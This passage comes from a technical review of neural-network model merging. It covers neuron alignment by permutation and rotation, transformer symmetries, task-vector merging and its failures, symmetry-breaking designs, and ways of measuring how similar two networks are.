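| Fully connected, EMNIST (handwritten characters) | 86% | 87% |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 50% | 69% |
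| VGG, CIFAR-10 | 57% | 62% |

In the ResNet20 test, the merged network was as accurate as the best single reference, and merging did not require finding out which reference was best.

A shared order removes the contradictions but not the underlying disagreement. In the example with angles, any consistent set of matches must pair at least two of the networks the wrong way round. The shared order also depends on the whole collection, so adding a sixth network can change the positions of neurons in the first five. It is therefore a standard for one group of networks, not a canonical form that could be computed from each network alone.

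The same issue affects the single-basin conjecture. Jordan and colleagues' version requires a suitable neuron order for each pair of networks, which could differ from pair to pair, while Ainsworth and colleagues' version requires each network to have one order that works with all the others at once. Only the stronger version would justify a common arrangement for every training run of an architecture. Crisostomi and colleagues merged three ResNet20s at 16 times the standard width with almost no rise in loss, which is evidence for the stronger version in wide networks, but tests on a few networks at a time cannot establish it for all of them.

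## Aligning two transformers

Reordering neurons can line up the feed-forward layers of two transformers, but not their residual streams or the insides of their attention heads. Those parts allow continuous changes such as rotations, so two training runs can store the same information along directions that are tilted relative to each other. Each coordinate of one model then corresponds to a combination of coordinates in the other.

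*Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers*, by Theus, Cabodi and colleagues, compares two ways of aligning a pair of small GPT-2 language models with the same search procedure. The loss barrier was 1.58 when the procedure could only reorder the coordinates of the residual stream, and 0.41 when it could rotate them.

### Four classes of transformation

Theus and colleagues sort the symmetries of a transformer into four classes and fit each one differently:

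| Class | What it allows | Where it applies | How the method handles it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation | Reordering | Neurons in each feed-forward layer | Solves an assignment problem |
| Semi-permutation | Reordering, and splitting a unit into weighted parts | Attention heads, ReLU neurons | Solves an assignment problem for the heads |
| Orthogonal | Rotation, possibly with a reflection | Residual stream, once the model uses RMSNorm | Solves a Procrustes problem |
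| Invertible | Any matrix that has an inverse | Between query and key, and between value and output | Compares the products, which do not change |

A head can be split in two because a layer adds up the outputs of its heads. A head with output matrix W_O does the same as two otherwise identical heads with output matrices 0.3·W_O and 0.7·W_O. The layer needs an unused head to hold the second copy. If both models have the same number of heads and use all of them, the heads can be reordered but not split.

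### The best rotation

Suppose the rows of two matrices A and B are matching vectors from two models, such as the vectors each model uses for the same list of tokens. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the orthogonal matrix O that minimises ‖A − BO‖², the sum of the squared differences between the entries of A and BO. Expanding the square gives

‖A − BO‖² = ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² − 2·tr(OᵀBᵀA),

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. The first two terms do not depend on O, because a rotation leaves the length of every row of B unchanged. The best O therefore maximises the trace.

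The singular value decomposition BᵀA = USVᵀ turns that trace into tr(ZS), where Z = VᵀOᵀU. This equals the sum of each singular value times the matching diagonal entry of Z. Since Z is orthogonal, none of its entries can exceed 1, and the singular values are never negative. The sum is therefore largest when Z is the identity matrix, which gives

O = UVᵀ.

The squared distance that remains is ‖A‖² + ‖B‖² minus twice the sum of the singular values.

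In two dimensions, let A have rows (2, 0) and (0, 1), and let B have rows (1.2, 1.6) and (−0.8, 0.6). Then BᵀA has rows (2.4, −0.8) and (3.2, 0.6). Its singular values are 4 and 1, and UVᵀ has rows (0.6, −0.8) and (0.8, 0.6), a rotation of about 53 degrees.

| Change to B | First row | Second row | Squared distance from A |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | (1.2, 1.6) | (−0.8, 0.6) | 4.0 |
| Swap the coordinates | (1.6, 1.2) | (0.6, −0.8) | 5.2 |
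| Multiply by UVᵀ | (2, 0) | (0, 1) | 0 |

The same formula works with activation matrices that have one row for each input both models process. If a singular value is zero, several rotations fit the data equally well.

### Fitting a whole model

The weight-matching version of the method needs no data. It repeats three updates, because the best answer to each depends on the other two:

- Heads: compare every head of A with every head of B by the squared distance between their query-key products plus that between their value-output products. Then choose the pairing with the lowest total.
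- Feed-forward neurons: choose the order that makes the incoming and outgoing weights most similar, as Ainsworth and colleagues do, after applying the current rotation to B.
- Residual stream: collect the weights along the residual path in each model, and solve one Procrustes problem for the whole network.

On Vision Transformers, which treat patches of an image as tokens, the barrier stopped falling after five rounds. When the researchers used a reordering instead of the rotation, additional rounds brought no significant improvement.

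Learned matching starts from this result and refines it with training data. Ainsworth and colleagues' third method trains the order of the neurons to reduce the loss of the averaged network, and learned matching extends this to the attention heads and the rotation of the residual stream. To learn the rotation, it adjusts an unrestricted matrix and, at each step, finds the nearest orthogonal matrix and applies that to B. It also gives A a random share of the mixture, between 40% and 60%, instead of always averaging the two models equally.

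The search applies only exact symmetries, so every version of B it can choose computes the same function. Theus and colleagues also tried "soft" permutations, which let one neuron correspond to a blend of several. These often improved the model halfway along the line, but the aligned B no longer computed quite the same function as the original.

### Results on images and text

The Vision Transformers had six layers, eight heads and a residual stream of width 256. The researchers trained them from four seeds on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, a similar collection with 100 categories. The two GPT-2 models had six layers, eight heads and a stream of width 512, and learned from BookCorpus, a collection of books. These dimensions imply about 3 million parameters in the layers of each Vision Transformer and about 45 million in each GPT-2, more than half of them in the token vectors. The loss barriers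 on test data were:

| Method | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-10 | Vision Transformer, CIFAR-100 | GPT-2, BookCorpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| No alignment | 1.69 | 2.46 | 4.35 |
| Activation matching | 1.27 | 2.11 | 4.04 |
| Weight matching | 0.36 | 0.69 | 1.57 |
| Learned matching, residual stream only reordered | 0.45 | 0.53 | 1.58 |
| Learned matching | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 |

The barrier of 0.41 is low but not negligible. A 0.41 rise in a language model's loss multiplies its perplexity, roughly the number of tokens it is choosing between, by about 1.5. Without alignment, the factor is about 77.

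Learned matching hardly changed the order of the heads and neurons that weight matching had found. It mainly corrected the rotation, usually by less than 45 degrees. When it started from the weight-matching result, learned matching brought the barrier between Vision Transformers on CIFAR-10 to zero within one or two passes through the data, but without that starting point a barrier remained after 15 passes.

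These results are good evidence that low-loss lines exist between separately trained transformers, but weaker evidence that the matched directions mean the same thing in both models. This is because learned matching directly minimises the loss of mixtures, and the GPT-2 rotation alone gives it 130,816 free parameters. Anyone transferring an interpretability finding from one model to the other would need to test the matched directions separately.

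### Rotating the attention heads

Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Permutation Symmetry of Transformers*, apply Procrustes inside the heads instead. For each head, they look for one rotation R that brings the query and key matrices of one model as close as possible to those of the other:

minimise ‖W_Q₁R − W_Q₂‖² + ‖W_K₁R − W_K₂‖²

Stacking the query matrix on top of the key matrix turns their alignment into a single Procrustes problem, which one singular value decomposition solves. A second rotation aligns the value and output matrices in the same way, and solving an assignment problem gives the order of the feed-forward neurons. The user can then merge the matched models by averaging or another standard method. The researchers report better merged models on language and vision tasks, even when they matched only some of the parameters.

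Allowing only rotations makes the problem easy to solve, but query and key matrices can differ by any invertible matrix, so some mismatch can remain. The method also does not change the coordinates of the residual stream, so it suits models whose streams already share coordinates, such as models fine-tuned (trained further) from the same base model. Two models trained from different random starts would also need a rotation of the stream.

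Maurya and colleagues also point out that, even after the best rotation, averaging two heads can produce a head that makes comparisons neither original made. For example, suppose two heads of size one read from a stream of width two. The first has query and key weights (1, 0), so it compares the first coordinates of two tokens. The second has query and key weights (0, 1), so it compares the second coordinates. Averaging gives (0.5, 0.5) for both query and key, so the merged head also compares the first coordinate of one token with the second coordinate of the other. No rotation fixes this, because the only choice for a head of size one is its sign, and flipping that makes the unwanted terms negative instead of removing them.

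### Merging the products instead

Maurya and colleagues avoid choosing coordinates inside a head. Their method, Sequential Local Operator Alignment (SLOA), merges the products W_QW_Kᵀ and W_VW_O and splits the results into separate matrices afterwards. It works through the network in the order in which signals pass through it:

1. Run each original model on a small set of unlabelled examples, usually 256 per task, and record the input and output of the current component.
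2. Run the partly merged model on the same examples, and record the input that the merged component will actually receive.
3. Find the component that best turns the inputs from step 2 into the outputs from step 1. A penalty keeps it close to the originals, especially in directions that the examples use.
4. For a product, keep the r largest singular values and split the result into two matrices of width r.
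5. Move on to the next component.

Step 3 is a least-squares problem because each component's output is linear in the product being merged. It also lets later components compensate for errors from earlier merges.

All the models in each test came from one pretrained model. The table gives average scores as percentages. In every row, "Best rival" is RegMean++, which fits each weight matrix separately.

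| Models merged | Separate models | Plain averaging | Best rival | SLOA, original head size | SLOA, larger heads |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8 image classifiers (ViT-B/32) | 90.4 | 66.3 | 84.4 | 84.9 | 85.5 |
| 20 image classifiers (ViT-B/32) | 89.8 | 61.1 | 74.5 | 80.1 | 81.0 |
| 7 RoBERTa models, language understanding | 84.8 | 61.7 | 71.4 | 79.1 | 79.8 |
| 3 LLaMA-2-7B models: mathematics, code, instructions | 54.9 | 33.0 | 46.5 | 48.2 | 49.2 |

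SLOA did not always score highest. With eight classifiers built on the larger ViT-B/16, SLOA with larger heads scored 88.0%, while Iso-CTS, which needs no data, scored 89.0%. Most of SLOA's gain came from the sequential correction rather than from merging products. On 20 tasks, adding only the query-key product or only the value-output product to that correction made results worse, but adding both improved them. For LLaMA-2, SLOA merged the query and key matrices separately because they have no single fixed product with rotary encoding.

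Step 4 has a cost because merged products may not fit into the original heads. In the example of two heads of size one, the average of the products has two singular values of 0.5. A head of size one can keep only one of them, so it would lose one model's comparison entirely. A head of size two keeps both but takes more computation. On ViT-B/16 with 20 tasks, Maurya and colleagues measured:

| Head size | Accuracy | Images per second | Memory |
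|---|---|---|---|
| 64 (original) | 82.4% | 3,261 | 0.60 GB |
| 128 | 83.5% | 2,712 | 0.65 GB |
| 256 | 83.7% | 1,999 | 0.83 GB |

Doubling the head size therefore raised accuracy by 1.1 points but reduced speed by 17%, and doubling it again added almost no accuracy. The merge took about three minutes, compared with two for RegMean++.

The products remove the freedom inside each head but still depend on the coordinates of the residual stream. If two training runs produce streams that differ only by a rotation O, the query-key product M in one becomes OᵀMO in the other. Merging products from independently trained models would therefore require aligning their streams first. Maurya and colleagues did not test alignment combined with merging products.

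### Mixture-of-experts models

Aligning two mixture-of-experts layers requires matching the experts as well as the neurons inside them. Tran and colleagues match the experts first, using one of two measures. One compares the gate weights after subtracting their average, which removes any shift common to all experts. The other compares the experts' own weights through the matrix AᵀA, where each row of A holds one neuron's incoming weights and bias, and a similar matrix for the outgoing weights. These matrices are sums over neurons, so they don't depend on the neurons' order. Ordinary weight matching then aligns the neurons within each pair of experts.

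The researchers tested this in 12-layer Vision Transformers with four experts in one layer, where they could try all 24 orders of the experts. Over ten pairs of models, the chosen order had an average rank between second and fifth. It left at most 3.4% of the barrier that the best order would have removed. The two measures worked about equally well. In further tests with Vision Transformers and GPT-2, the researchers found low-loss lines for dense gates, sparse gates and a design in which one expert is always active.

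However, each pair of models shared all weights except those of the experts, because the researchers replaced feed-forward layers with randomly initialised experts and trained only those. The residual streams therefore already had the same coordinates, which explains why reordering was enough. The experiments support the matching of experts within a shared model, but do not show that two mixture-of-experts language models trained from scratch can be aligned.

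### Larger models and different designs

The largest independently trained language models that these methods have connected with a low barrier are small GPT-2s. Those of Theus and colleagues have about 45 million parameters, and the GPT-2 models that Zhang, Kim and colleagues trained with AdamW and Muon gave similar barriers. In 2024 Verma and Elbayad lowered but did not remove the barrier between separately trained BERT models, whose base version has about 110 million parameters. The experiments with 7 billion parameters all used models with a common base. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* (2025) also covers only such models and leaves out neuron alignment. These results therefore don't show that two separately pretrained models with billions of parameters can be averaged after alignment.

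Different widths are the easiest mismatch to handle. A matrix with 512 rows and 256 columns can place a stream of width 256 inside one of width 512 without changing any lengths or angles. After a constant correction for RMSNorm, the widened model computes the same function as the original. Theus and colleagues tried this with Vision Transformers of those two widths. The loss rose noticeably near the smaller model, and they found no added loss only in mixtures that gave the larger model a greater share.

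Transformers with different numbers of attention heads can in principle be aligned, because a head can be split in two without changing the function the model computes. Theus and colleagues don't report testing this. Grouped-query attention would complicate the splitting, since all the heads in a group must keep sharing their keys and values.

If two models use different tokenisers, the programs that divide text into tokens, row 500 of the token matrix may stand for a whole word in one model and a fragment of another word in the other. The rows then no longer provide matching vectors for Procrustes. Fitting the rotation only on tokens that both vocabularies contain would avoid this, but the merged model would still need a single vocabulary for its input and output. If the models have different numbers of layers, some layers have no counterpart.

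Chen, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Can Heterogeneous Language Models Be Fused?*, conclude that arithmetic on raw weights has no standard meaning across families such as Llama and Qwen. They instead transfer adapters, the small matrices that fine-tuning adds to a frozen model. They train a separate network to adjust a Llama adapter using Qwen adapters as input, pairing the two models' layers from the last one backwards. On six information-extraction tasks, the result had an average F1 score (which combines precision and recall) of 71.4, compared with 67.6 for the best merge of specialised Llama models and 78.4 for Llama models fine-tuned separately for each task. The method moves skills between different designs, but it replaces alignment with a learned network and does not produce equivalent weights.

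Activations are easier to align than weights, since two models can be run on the same text even if their layers have nothing in common. *Five Architectures, One Shared Space* (Gabriel, Olawuyi et al., 2026) aligned the activations of four transformers from different organisations and one state-space model, which carries information forward in a running summary instead of using attention. The study used generalised Procrustes analysis, which rotates every model's activations towards a common average, recalculates the average and repeats, so that no model serves as the reference. The models organised the same text in clearly related ways, most strongly in their final layers. Even the weakest pairing, which involved the state-space model, matched at 35 to 43 times the rate expected by chance. Researchers can use such a shared space to compare models with different designs, but it does not give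 them a common set of weights to average.

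## Deciding whether to align before merging

Most people who merge models today don't need to align them, because they usually start with fine-tuned copies of one pretrained model, whose neurons normally keep their original positions. Alignment matters when the models began from different random weights. If the neurons already line up but the tasks require incompatible changes to the weights, alignment cannot help, and another way of combining the models may work better.

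### Why fine-tuned copies already line up

Let θ₀ be the weights of the base model and θᵢ the weights after fine-tuning on task i. The difference τᵢ = θᵢ − θ₀ is called a task vector. Task arithmetic merges n fine-tuned models by adding their task vectors to the base:

θ = θ₀ + λ(τ₁ + τ₂ + … + τₙ)

With λ = 1, the merged model receives every change in full. With λ = 1/n, it is the plain average of the fine-tuned models.

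The formula works only if each position in the weight list has the same role in every model. Song and Zheng (2026) explain in *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* that copies of the same pretrained model meet this condition because their hidden units already have the same roles before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning then usually changes the weights too little to reassign those roles.

Suppose the base model is the two-neuron network from the first section, f(x) = 2·ReLU(x − 1) + 3·ReLU(−x + 2). Fine-tuning the base on one task raises the first outgoing weight from 2 to 2.4, which gives model A. Fine-tuning the base on another task raises the second outgoing weight from 3 to 3.6, which gives model B.

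| Model | Output at x = 0 | Output at x = 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Base | 6 | 4 |
| A | 6 | 4.8 |
| B | 7.2 | 4 |
| Both task vectors added to the base | 7.2 | 4.8 |
| Average of A and B | 6.6 | 4.4 |
| Both added, after swapping B's neurons | 8 | 4 |
| Average, after swapping B's neurons | 2.75 | 2.75 |

Adding the task vectors keeps both improvements, while averaging keeps half of each. Swapping B's neurons doesn't change B's function, but the merge then fails because it applies A's change to the wrong neuron. The averaged network outputs 2.75 for every x.

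Song and Zheng also bound the damage from averaging two models. The averaged model's loss exceeds the average of the two models' losses by at most (K/8)·‖θ₁ − θ₂‖², where θ₁ and θ₂ are the models' parameters and K limits how quickly the slope of the loss can change. The bound grows with the square of the distance between the models, so it is smaller for fine-tuned copies, which tend to be close together, than for separately trained models.

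### What merging language models gains

Shared coordinates make a merge possible but do not guarantee that it is useful. *A Systematic Study of In-the-Wild Model Merging for Large Language Models* merged publicly available fine-tuned models, 12 for each of four Llama and Qwen base models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. The table gives the average change in accuracy from the base model, in percentage points, over 16 general benchmarks:

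| Method | 2 models merged | 12 models merged |
|---|---|---|
| Task arithmetic | −0.02 | +1.02 |
| TIES | +0.11 | +0.13 |
| Model Stock | +0.02 | +0.13 |
| TSV-Merge | −1.41 | −2.36 |
| Iso-C | −0.47 | −5.36 |

TIES is designed to reduce conflicts between task vectors. It keeps only the largest changes in each vector, picks the sign with the larger total change for every weight, and discards changes of the opposite sign. Model Stock moves only part of the way from the base model to the average of the fine-tuned models. TSV-Merge and Iso-C adjust the singular values or directions of the changes.

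The oldest and simplest method did best, but it gained only about one point. That still compares well with the individual fine-tuned models, since only a quarter of them beat their own base on these benchmarks. The two methods that lost accuracy also moved the weights much farther from the base. The study measured general ability, so it doesn't establish how much of each model's speciality survived.

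### When the tasks conflict

Suppose a third task lowers the first outgoing weight in the example from 2 to 1.6, which gives model C. At x = 3, A outputs 4.8 and C outputs 3.2. Adding both task vectors to the base model cancels the changes, so the merged model outputs 4, the same as the base model. The neurons already correspond correctly, so reordering them cannot help.

Cao, Ran and colleagues (2026), in *An Empirical Study and Theoretical Explanation on Task-Level Model-Merging Collapse*, found failures of this kind in real models. They fine-tuned each base model separately on eight language tasks and merged the eight results. Plain averaging barely affected some tasks and wrecked others. These are the accuracies of the fine-tuned and merged Qwen2.5 models, in per cent:

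| Task | 3 billion parameters | 7 billion | 14 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| SST-2: is a film review positive? | 95.4 → 93.7 | 96.0 → 94.5 | 97.1 → 95.1 |
| QQP: do two questions mean the same? | 84.2 → 62.6 | 88.0 → 63.2 | 88.7 → 62.4 |
| WNLI: what does a pronoun refer to? | 73.2 → 38.0 | 78.9 → 19.7 | 84.5 → 12.7 |

WNLI has two possible answers, so the merged models did worse than guessing, and the larger models did worst. The other merging methods did not fix this. In a statistical test, the task had a very strong effect on the loss of accuracy (p ≈ 2 × 10⁻³⁶), while the merging method had no significant effect (p = 0.58). The method still matters in some cases. On Llama 3.1 8B, plain averaging lost 22% of the original accuracy, while DARE, which randomly drops some changes and enlarges the rest, lost 66%.

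Cao and colleagues then tested what predicts merging failure across 28 pairs of Qwen2.5-3B models. Four measures of conflict between the weights, including the share of opposite signs, had no significant correlation with the damage from merging. The distance between the models' hidden activations on the same inputs did correlate significantly with the damage, for every merging method except DARE. This may be because, if two models' activations are a distance Δ apart, any merged model's activations must be at least Δ/2 from those of one of them.

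This distance can also help choose what to merge. In one group of eight models, the worst-affected task lost 71% of its score. When the researchers replaced that task with a more compatible one, the worst loss was 18%, and a second replacement gave 19%. Activation distances are meaningful here because the models share a base model. Between separately trained models, a large distance may only mean that the coordinates differ.

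### Which models need alignment

Separately pretrained models need alignment because they start from different random weights, so neurons in the same position can end up with different roles. Federated training, in which several devices or organisations train on their own data and share only weights, may need it too. If every participant starts from the same central model, the neurons already correspond, but otherwise the neurons must be matched before the weights are averaged. *Deep Model Merging* (Khan, Nief and colleagues, 2024) describes two methods for doing this, PFNM and FedMA.

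Long fine-tuning is harder to judge because the copies drift apart, so their neurons could in principle stop corresponding. Kozodoi, Afolabi and Butler (2026), in *Are we Merging the Right Models?*, fine-tuned Qwen 3.5 models with 0.8 to 4 billion parameters for up to five times as long as it took to reach the best validation loss. The loss barrier between models for different tasks grew steadily but stayed below 0.35. Plain averaging lost 14 to 23 points of accuracy by the end. TIES, however, worked best on models trained past their optimum, gaining 2.5 to 8.7 points over merging at the optimum.

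If neurons had changed places, TIES should have suffered as well, so lost correspondence is an unlikely explanation for most of the damage. Kozodoi and colleagues did not test alignment, though, and they trained only small adapters, which limit how far a model can move. Full fine-tuning at a high learning rate could behave differently. In such cases it is better to measure the barrier than to guess:

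1. Measure the loss of both models and of several mixtures on the straight line between them, using data from every task.
2. Align one model to the other and confirm that its outputs have not changed.
3. Measure the same mixtures again.

| Barrier before | Barrier after | Likely cause | Next step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Low | Low | Coordinates already agree, or very wide networks interfere little | Merge without alignment |
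| High | Low | Coordinates differed | Merge the aligned models |
| High | High | Poor matching, lost variance or different mechanisms | Try another alignment method and REPAIR, then consider not merging weights |

Weight matching is a useful extra check. If it leaves nearly every neuron in its original position, the models still share an order, so a high barrier must have some other cause.

When the models learned different tasks, the test also needs a separate loss for each task. Lotfi, Caccia and colleagues (2026), in *Trade-offs in Ensembling, Merging and Routing Among Parameter-Efficient Experts*, distinguish connectivity on a mixture of tasks from connectivity on each task. Suppose model A has a loss of 0.2 on task 1 and 1.0 on task 2, model B has the reverse, and the model made by averaging them has a loss of 0.5 on both. On an equal mixture of the tasks, A and B each have a loss of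 0.6 and the merged model has a loss of 0.5. The barrier on the mixture may therefore be zero, even though the merged model is much worse than each specialist at its own task.

An average score across tasks can also hide damage to safety training. In Kozodoi and colleagues' 4-billion-parameter models, no model merged by plain averaging refused more than 25.5% of harmful requests, whereas merging with TIES reached 68.5%.

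Song and Zheng calculate the barrier in a third way, by subtracting the larger of the two end losses from the peak loss. If the end losses are 0.2 and 0.4 and the peak is 0.5, their barrier is 0.1, while the definition used here gives 0.2.

### Removing the freedom before training

Researchers who control training can remove the freedom by design instead. *The Empirical Impact of Neural Parameter Symmetries, or Lack Thereof* tests the fixed-weight networks mentioned in the first section, in which every neuron has its own pattern of fixed random weights. It also tests a design that replaces the activation function with

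σ(x) = sigmoid(Fx) ⊙ x,

where F is a fixed random matrix and ⊙ multiplies entry by entry. Each neuron's output then depends on a fixed mixture of all the neurons in its layer, so reordering them changes the function. In both designs, all the networks that someone may later merge must use the same fixed numbers.

The researchers trained pairs of networks from different random starts and measured the rise in test loss at the midpoint:

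| Network | Standard | Standard, aligned | Altered activation | Fixed weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully connected, MNIST | 0.19 | Below 0.01 | 0.12 | Below 0.01 |
| ResNet, CIFAR-10 | 3.29 | 2.04 | 2.52 | 0.93 |
| ResNet at 8× width, CIFAR-10 | 2.64 | 0.51 | 1.49 | 0.03 |
| Graph network, citation data | 1.48 | 0.27 | 0.90 | 0.10 |

Fixing weights worked better than aligning standard networks with the methods of Ainsworth and colleagues. However, the fixed values had to be far larger than normal starting weights, with a standard deviation of about 1 rather than 0.03. The paper's proof that no reorderings remain covers only weights fixed at zero, so the evidence for the version used in practice is experimental.

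Distance in weight space is a poor substitute for measuring the barrier. In a separate collection of 10,000 standard and 10,000 fixed-weight ResNets, the average distance per weight between two networks was 0.0034 for the standard design and 0.0051 for the fixed-weight design, so the low barriers did not come from networks ending up closer together.

The design lowers accuracy and slows training. In that collection, test accuracy averaged 73.8% for standard networks and 64.0% for fixed-weight ones. Standard networks took about 11 passes through the data to reach 70% training accuracy, while the most heavily altered took up to 72. Accuracy fell less for graph networks, from 71.6% to 70.1% on validation data. A merge would have to be very valuable to justify the larger drop in accuracy. The experiments did not include transformers.

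*Symmetry Breaking in Transformers for Efficient and Interpretable Training* (Silverstein, Kunin and Shyam, 2026) targets the rotations inside attention heads. In a GPT-2 model with 124 million parameters, these rotations account for 580,608 dimensions, or about 0.5% of the parameter count. The method adds random biases to the queries and values and draws new ones for every training batch. The model cannot learn these biases, so it cannot rotate them along with its weights. After training, the model uses their mean.

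The researchers trained on 500 million tokens and compared validation losses, taking the best of two seeds:

| Optimiser | Standard attention | With random biases |
|---|---|---|
| Energy Conserving Descent | 3.93 | 3.35 |
| Gradient descent with momentum | 3.84 | 3.67 |
| SOAP | 3.49 | 3.33 |
| AdamW | 3.38 | 3.53 |

The biases helped three optimisers but hurt AdamW, the usual choice. The large gain for Energy Conserving Descent, a method borrowed from physics, also depended on an unusual activation function. With GELU, it shrank from about 0.49 to 0.03.

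These experiments concern training, and their main results include no merging test. The design also still allows rotations that keep the mean query bias fixed, which have no effect on the finished model. In the version shown in the table, the value biases have a mean of zero and the same spread in every direction, so they do not push separate runs toward the same value coordinates. The residual stream can also still rotate. Two models trained this way might therefore still need alignment.

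### Merging compared with its rivals

Merging produces one model that costs no more to run than any of the originals, and it needs little or no training. Its rivals avoid the problem of coordinates because they combine outputs or training data instead of weights:

| Approach | What it requires | Cost of running the result |
|---|---|---|
| Merging | Models with the same design and coordinates | One model |
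| Ensembling | Models with compatible outputs | Every model, for every input |
| Distillation | Inputs, access to the original models and a training run | One model |
| Joint training | The training data for every task | One model |

Lotfi and colleagues compared these approaches using adapters for Phi-2, a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. They combined ten adapters, each trained on a cluster of related tasks, and tested the results on all 256 tasks without identifying the task to the system. Ensembling had a lower loss than merging, even when the researchers trained the merging proportions. Distilling the best ensemble into one model did slightly better than a plain ensemble but required two rounds of training. Routing, which chooses a different mixture of adapters for each input, did best, but it needs a trained router whose size grows with the number of adapters.

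A single adapter trained jointly on all 256 tasks did worse than even plain merging. Khan, R and P (2026), in *Altair-Nidhogg*, found the opposite with Laya, a model of 421 million parameters that answers multiple-choice questions. They trained four specialists, each with one additional kind of training data, and measured how much of the specialists' improvement each combined model kept:

| Method | Improvement kept | Change in general accuracy |
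|---|---|---|
| Average of the four | 52% | +1.7 points |
| All task vectors added in full | 42% | −9.0 points |
| TIES | 64% | +1.5 points |
| Joint training, first run | 120% | +0.3 points |
| Joint training, second run | 116% | +0.9 points |

Ensembles kept 26% to 54%, depending on how the researchers combined the predictions, and needed four or five passes per question. The figures for merging are uncertain, partly because replacing one specialist with a copy trained from another seed moved the average's score by up to 8 points, but joint training's lead is much larger than that. A Laya training run takes about five minutes on one consumer graphics card, so merging saves little training time here.

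The two studies may disagree about joint training because their setups differ. Laya's joint runs updated the whole model for four related additions, while Lotfi and colleagues trained one small adapter on 256 tasks. Joint training seems the safer choice when the data are available and the model has enough capacity. Merging is more attractive when the data are private or lost, or when retraining costs too much.

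Developers of large language models increasingly use distillation to combine specialists. *Motif 3* (2026) describes a model that learned from seven specialists, and the *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes one that learned from twelve. According to *A Formula-Driven Survey and Research Agenda for On-Policy Distillation* (2026), DeepSeek-V4 used more than ten. In this method, the student model writes its own answers, and the specialist in the relevant subject supplies a training signal for each token. Keeping the specialists available takes a lot of hardware, and Solar's developers gave them dedicated machines.

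This shows what developers prefer, but not that distillation always works better than merging. *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites one study in which merging recovered most of the gains of distillation, and another in which distillation beat averaging for video specialists. The two methods can also be combined. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) merges the specialists to create the student's starting weights, which brings the student's predictions closer to the specialists', and then distils.

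### Whether a canonical form would make merging easier

Kutomanov argues for canonical forms on the assumption that mismatched neurons are the main obstacle to merging, which is usually not true for fine-tuned copies of one model. Putting each copy into canonical form could even create a mismatch. If fine-tuning slightly changes two nearly equal biases, sorting neurons by bias can swap the two neurons in one copy but not in the others. Averaging the copies then mixes the weights of different neurons.

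Computing the reordering once, from the base model, and applying it to every copy avoids this but brings no benefit. Averaging models that have all been reordered in the same way gives the same function as averaging the original models. The same is true of applying one fixed set of rescalings or rotations to every copy.

The argument is stronger for independently trained models, since merging them does require common coordinates. A canonical form could provide these without requiring the owners to exchange weights, and each new model would need processing only once. But the owners could get the same advantage by agreeing on a public reference network and aligning to it, which avoids the abrupt changes that sorting causes. The learned canonical form of Boufalis and colleagues gave smoother paths between small classifiers than alignment did, but only by replacing the originals with approximate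 copies.

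## Measuring how alike two networks are

Someone comparing two networks may want to know whether one is a modified copy of the other, whether they give the same answers, or whether they represent their inputs in similar ways. Each question needs its own measure, because the answers can differ for the same pair. In distillation, for example, a student network starts from new random weights and learns to imitate a teacher network's outputs, so it behaves like the teacher but is not a modified copy of it.

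### Comparing weights and outputs

The obvious test for a copy disguised only by known symmetries is to align the two networks and measure the straight-line distance between their weights. A perfect alignment brings the distance to zero, or close to zero if the copyist also fine-tuned the model a little. The distance is much less informative about separately trained networks, partly because of the redundant neurons described earlier. A distance of 50, for example, can only be interpreted against a baseline, such as the distance between unrelated networks of the same design after the same alignment.

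The simplest measure of behaviour is the disagreement rate, the share of inputs on which two models choose different answers. If the models are right on fractions a and b of the inputs, they disagree on at least |a − b| of them and at most (1 − a) + (1 − b), because they can disagree only where at least one is wrong. Two models with 99% accuracy therefore disagree on at most 2% of the inputs. Two models with 70% accuracy could disagree on anywhere from 0% to 60%, so equal accuracy is weak evidence that they behave alike.

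*TokenPrint* (2026) compares language models by the tokens that each ranks highest after the same prompts. Some overlap arises by chance because a few tokens are common in all text. This chance level varies by a factor of four across model families, so the method estimates it separately for each pair of models by comparing lists from mismatched prompts. The 32-bit and 16-bit versions of one model had an overlap of 0.98. GPT-2 and OPT, trained independently on overlapping web text, scored 0.40. A model and its fine-tuned version also scored 0.40, so similar outputs alone cannot prove copying.

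### LayerDistance

Kutomanov's LayerDistance compares two layers by when their neurons are active. The method has five steps:

1. Choose a sample of inputs, and record which of them activate each neuron in the two layers.
2. Leave out neurons that are always or never active, and keep only one neuron from any group with identical records.
3. For every pair of neurons, one from each network, calculate the Jaccard distance. This is 1 minus the number of inputs that activate both neurons divided by the number that activate at least one.
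4. Match the neurons one to one so that the total distance is as small as possible.
5. Average the distances of the matched pairs.

If one neuron is active on inputs 1 to 4 and another on inputs 2 to 6, both are active on three of the six inputs, so their distance is 0.5. A LayerDistance of 0 means matched neurons are active on exactly the same inputs, and 1 means they are never active together. Reordering the neurons or rescaling them by a positive factor does not change the distance, because neither changes which inputs each neuron is active on.

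Long activation records are slow to compare, so Kutomanov shortens them with MinHash. MinHash shuffles the inputs and records the first one that activates each neuron. Two neurons get the same entry exactly when the first input to activate either of them activates both. The probability of a match is the number of inputs that activate both neurons divided by the number that activate at least one. After K shuffles, the fraction of entries that differ therefore estimates the Jaccard distance d, with a standard error of √(d(1 − d)/K).

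The sample can be a larger burden. Kutomanov uses statistical learning theory to calculate how many inputs would be enough to estimate every neuron's activation rate to within 5 percentage points, with 99% confidence. The number is 15,823 for a layer with 2 inputs and 32 neurons, and about 2.05 million for one with 512 inputs and 2,048 neurons.

The experiment used two networks, each with 2 inputs, 32 hidden ReLU neurons and one output, to decide whether a point lay inside the ellipse x₁²/9 + x₂²/16 = 1. The sample had 16,000 points, spread evenly over a square from −10 to 10 in each direction. After 20 passes through the training data, both networks were about 99% accurate. The LayerDistance between their hidden layers was 0.1696 with K = 512, and 0.1560 with exact Jaccard distances. Kutomanov interprets this as relatively high functional similarity.

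The average conceals a wide spread, from 0.004 for the closest pair to 0.83 for the most distant:

| Estimated distance between matched neurons | Number of pairs |
|---|---|
| Below 0.10 | 16 |
| 0.10 to 0.25 | 7 |
| 0.25 to 0.45 | 7 |
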